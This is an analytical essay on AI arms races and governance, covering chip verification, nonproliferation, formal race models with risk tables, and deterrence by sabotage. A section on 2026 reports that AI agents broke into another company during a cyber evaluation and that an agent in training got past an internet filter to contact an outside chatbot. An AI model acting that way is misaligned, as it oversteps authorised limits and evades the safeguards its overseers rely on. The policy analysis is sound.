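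The main danger in inspecting an AI programme is that inspectors will learn what is inside the building, since satellites have usually photographed the building itself already. Stolen model weights can be used immediately, which lowers *s*, the openness a developer's government can tolerate. The possibility of small hidden computing clusters raises *a*, the openness its rival needs. Baker's confidential chip logs are meant to close the gap between the two by giving inspectors proof of compliance without access to the model.

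In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are harder to control than others. Inspectors must look more closely when the two uses are hard for an outsider to distinguish, and they will see more besides the technology itself when it is deeply embedded in armies and the economy. Control is hardest when both conditions hold, because inspectors then need wide access and every visit exposes unrelated secrets.

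Military AI is hard to restrict by treaty because it is hard to separate from civilian AI. Armies use versions of commercial models, and the data centres that serve those models may also hold the records of banks and hospitals. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can ban weapons that depend on an ordinary industry, though Assad's hidden chemical bombs show how much a determined member can conceal. Limiting all very large training runs would avoid the need to tell military training from civilian, but it would also restrict profitable civilian work. Governments would probably accept such a limit only if they thought the runs themselves were dangerous.

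### The uses of the nuclear comparison

In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. They considered how destructive each technology could be, what it cost, how complex it was, how far its civilian and military uses overlapped, and how hard it was to monitor. They judged AI to be close to the worst case for control because it might be very destructive, cheap to use and hard to monitor. Training the leading models has since come to require 300-megawatt sites, so their judgement on cost and monitoring now fits copied and smaller models much better than the training of frontier ones.

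Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and argues that many of them do not depend on the two being alike. Her argument responds to critics, who often dismiss the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology made mainly by companies and difficult to detect. Some of the works use nuclear concepts such as deterrence to describe where AI differs, while others look for failures to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Other countries could see a chip regime run by a few rich countries in the same way.

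The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz argues persuasively that a comparison can be useful even when the match is poor. But being easier to discuss does not make a proposal practical, and much of the research she reviews concludes that a direct copy of the IAEA would not work for AI.

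### Nonproliferation or resilience

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, as they do with fissile material. They want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is, developers to guard model weights against theft, and companies to build safeguards into their models and check who uses the riskiest abilities. Much as Bostrom does about pathogens, they reason that a single attack could be catastrophic, so rivals such as the United States and China would have a common interest in preventing it.

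Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this kind of nonproliferation will fail. The knowledge needed to build AI models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to watch more and more people to keep a given ability scarce. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also make the system fragile, because one leak or flaw could affect everyone. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening the defences an attacker would have to get past. For example, an AI model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud however the sender wrote the message.

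Restrictions on AI cannot last. Suppose an ability takes 100,000 H100 chips to train today, and better methods cut the computing it needs by two-thirds each year. After about four and a half years, 750 chips could do the same training in the same time, and the run would fit under the American rental limit. The restriction could end much sooner if the model's weights were released openly or stolen.

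Four and a half years would still be valuable to someone defending a hospital network or preparing for an epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for cyber attacks, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, often within days. It is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than installing a software update. Where defences take longer to build, there is a good argument for restricting the newest models and their chips in the meantime, even though the restriction will eventually fail.

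## How the number of rivals and their secrecy shape an arms race

Controls can only delay the spread of AI, so more actors will probably have advanced systems in time, and each will have to decide how fast to move while it watches the others. When hostile states compete in this way to build up military power, as they have with nuclear weapons, they are in an arms race. *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025) describes nuclear arms races as open-ended, with no prize except the comfort of expecting to deter or defeat an enemy. The American arsenal peaked at 31,000 weapons in 1967. The Soviet arsenal kept growing to an estimated 40,000 in 1986, although by 1972 both governments had recognised that extra weapons brought no security if the other side added them too.

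Scholars tend to avoid calling the competition over AI as a whole an "arms race", according to Hatz, because AI is used throughout the economy and is not a specific weapon. Many prefer "technology race", which still allows for an arms race in military AI within the wider competition. "Technology race" also suits a contest to be first with a new technology, whereas the superpowers spent most of the Cold War competing to have more of the weapons they both already had.

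### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. In his view, leaders blunder into conventional wars because they expect to win with bearable losses, which they cannot expect when the enemy might destroy several of their cities. A state can pose this threat with only a few weapons that would survive an attack. Waltz concluded that new nuclear states would have little reason to race, because a small arsenal deters about as well as a large one.

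Scott Sagan replied that Waltz treats a state as if it were one careful person. In practice, military organisations with their own routines and interests look after the weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it has the bomb. They may also fail to protect their own weapons against a first strike, and Waltz's argument depends on that protection.

Accidents worried Sagan too. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an American base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at a base in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

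No two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war, which supports Waltz. But Caughley cites the view that a nuclear build-up is most dangerous in its early stages, and India and Pakistan had a serious crisis over Kashmir within a few years of their 1998 tests. Waltz may be right about states with secure arsenals, but every new nuclear state has to get through the early stages first.

Each new nuclear state also adds a potentially dangerous relationship with every existing one. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 for two states, 3 for three and 36 for nine. A tenth would add nine more. Many pairs, such as Britain and France, are harmless, so counting pairs overstates the danger.

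But even one extra rival can make a settlement much harder. Caughley suggests that the United States might want as many weapons as Russia and China combined, while Russia and China might each insist on matching the United States. If Russia and China have *A* weapons each, the United States wants 2*A*, and Russia and China then want 2*A* each. No arsenals above zero would satisfy all three.

### A model of a race to build AI

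Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how the number of competitors might affect the risk of an AI disaster. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

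The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But when it wins, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

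*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Competition leaves everyone worse off. With two teams, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution.

The result depends heavily on *μ*. When *μ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When *μ* is 2, skill counts for more, and the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, instead of doubling *μ* has the same effect, because only the ratio of *μ* to *e* matters in this case.

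### How knowing more can raise the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams take more precautions than weak ones. A team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *μ* = *e* = 1, this is *c*/2. The strongest possible team is then as careful as every team was when no team knew even its own capability, and the others are less careful, so the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent.

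If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, *Δ*. Suppose the leader's safety level is *s* and the enmity between teams is *e*. To win, the second team must set its safety slightly more than *Δ* below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore lower its safety enough to win whenever *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader has to reduce its own safety to that level to stay ahead. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent.

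These are the risks that the formulas give when enmity is 1:

| Teams | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Letting teams know each other's capabilities does the most harm when capability matters a great deal. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is high only when the winner is weak, which means that every team is weak. If teams know everyone's capability, one close rival is enough to make even a strong leader take a high risk.

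Low enmity can reverse this. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows every team's capability. Adding rivals can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. In most other cases, adding teams raises the risk.

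### Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

P(state 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

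where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99 percent chance when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, this becomes the earlier model.

When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, so it usually takes more care. If capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, but states that learn they are close drop their precautions. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below.

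Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He may have hoped that the United States would give up, but he offered no proof, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles of its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union openly demonstrated what it could do, but it was only slightly ahead. The United States launched its first satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December.

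The missile case gives only partial support to the model. The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew it was ahead, and ignorance cannot explain that buildup. The cases also mainly show how fast states built weapons, while the model is about the precautions they dropped. South Africa's secret bomb programme, used as the example of a close race that secrecy kept calm, does not fit because no neighbour was close to having a bomb. The Allies' overestimate of the German bomb project is a better example of how secrecy can speed up a race.

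AI races may become more decisive over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work. Larger training runs have since improved language models fairly predictably, which suggests that *m* is high and that openness is more dangerous. But better methods still let some developers do more with less compute, so a lead in chips does not guarantee a win.

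### Close rivals and frustrated laggards

The most dangerous rival may be one that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait until it understands the technology better.

A laggard that is far behind gives up because it would probably lose even if it cut corners, but a hostile and fairly capable one gambles on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. A close race is therefore safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. Hatz's review mentions only the danger from closely matched competitors and omits the case where a close race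 is safer.

Safety research can also backfire. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, the most cautious outcome is that both states hold back from the most powerful version of a technology if each deployment has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing it from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each use safer but raise the total risk, because there would be many more uses. Further improvements would reduce the total risk. When enmity is high, states are already willing to deploy dangerous technology, so safety research is more likely to help.

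This result does not justify keeping safety methods secret in general, because it applies only to partial improvements that change a government's decision to deploy, and it assumes both sides know the risk accurately. A developer that underestimates the danger might deploy anyway, in which case better safety methods would be a clear gain.

### Assumptions that fit AI badly

In all three models, the race ends when somebody wins, but AI developers release similar systems within months of one another and then start on the next ones. A company that loses one round can still sell its system and compete again, which lowers *e*. In the first model, with five teams and *μ* = 1, the risk falls from 80 percent to zero if losing is only a fifth as bad as a disaster.

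If developers expect AI to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes permanent, they will behave as if there were only one winner. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Such beliefs can produce a dangerous race even if they are wrong, because each side chooses its precautions according to what it thinks it could lose.

The models also leave out copying. A follower that can distil a leader's AI model or download an open one loses less by coming second, and the leader gains less by coming first. Both effects reduce the pressure to skip precautions. But copying also means that the risk no longer depends only on the winner's precautions, since someone else can remove the safeguards from a copied model. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a related case, in which the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions,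 because each has less influence over the total risk.

The three models also assume a fixed number of competitors who cannot bargain. If the American government set binding rules for its five leading developers, they would behave more like one team. With one Chinese competitor, the race would then have two teams instead of six, and the risk by the simplest formula would be 50 percent instead of 83 percent. These percentages show how much a government might achieve at home before reaching any agreement abroad, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e*.

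In the first model, a worse disaster should make everyone more careful, because *e* falls if the harm from a disaster grows while the harm from losing the race stays the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that players may deploy early however large the catastrophe is. This is probably because a shared disaster hurts a player whoever causes it, so holding back protects a player much less when a rival is going to deploy anyway than when there is no rival.

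That argument depends on what the rival would do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that one state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too. The second claim is plausible for the United States and China, which watch each other closely, but a government would have to be fairly sure that its restraint made its rival less likely to race.

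### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In their view, no state would make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

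*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. It cites precedents such as the Allied attacks on the German bomb project and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that a system of mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

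The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on preventive action. A nuclear state can wait until it is attacked, but under MAIM a government has to act before its rival reaches the threshold, so it must be able to detect when the rival is getting close.

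An essay from the Modern War Institute argues that it may be impossible to tell when a rival has built superintelligence. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly had ended. Superintelligence would leave no such particles, and its own developers might take a while to recognise it. The essay adds that DeepSeek's progress surprised American observers, as Sputnik had in 1957.

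MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that states have not agreed on clear limits that would justify an attack if crossed, and that sabotage may not stop progress for long. Wrecking a data centre does not destroy a model if its owner has another copy of the weights. The threat of sabotage could also push states to hide their work, which would make limits even harder to monitor.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends deterrence by sabotage against critics at RAND, who call such threats unilateral and coercive. It replies that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that governments will come to accept this kind of deterrence as they once came to accept nuclear deterrence. They may well do so, but each government would still have to decide when to sabotage a rival, knowing that it loses if it waits too long. That pressure to act early is dangerous because a government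 that responds to a false alarm may start a war over an ordinary training run.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

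OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing them and running them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

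On a simple reading, the race models predict that a leading developer with close rivals will drop precautions. The pauses are therefore evidence that losing a few weeks hurts developers less than the models assume, or that an accident hurts them more. Much of the harm from a runaway agent falls on the company that made it, through investigations, lost customers and tighter regulation. But the companies paused after something had already gone wrong, and most of the pauses lasted only weeks, so they show that developers respond to accidents but not that they take enough care to prevent them.

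Anthropic's policy change in February fits the first model much better. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company had pledged to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but it will no longer do so unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the rule *s* = *Δ*/*e*, in which a leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is.

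### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment and that Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had held back a model.

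Evaluators could report on each company's precautions while keeping its technical progress confidential. None of the three models includes this possibility; they cover what happens when rivals learn one another's capabilities. Such reports could allow each company to promise to be careful as long as the others were. Without them, a company that slows down has to trust that its rivals are doing the same.

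Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that pauses and treaties are unwise and unlikely to work. He says they need everyone to comply, and that reliable verification is nearly impossible because anyone can hide or falsify software and training data. This objection is strong against a ban on AI drones, whose parts and programs are already widely available, but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which are much harder to hide.

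President Trump favours voluntary measures. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Because nobody can enforce the accord in court, a company that expects its rivals to ignore it has the same reason to cut corners as before.

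### The dialogue between the United States and China

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American name for the talks is the "super intelligence" dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called them simply an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

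The channel resembles the direct communications that American and Soviet leaders set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI agent attacked a foreign network without orders, its government could say so before the other side treated the attack as deliberate. This would not require revealing how close the two governments were in capability, information that can make a race more dangerous. Each would still have to believe the other's explanation, and a government could falsely blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent.

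In a larger bargain, each side would need something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Ferguson mentions a similar proposal for the United States to give up its export controls in exchange for an AI safety treaty with China. That would give China a reason to accept limits, but more chips would also help it catch up. If Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are right, a smaller gap would make the race safer only if the two states were very hostile and China was already capable enough to gamble. If the states were less hostile, a smaller gap could make the race more dangerous, and the treaty's limits would have to offset the danger added by the chips.
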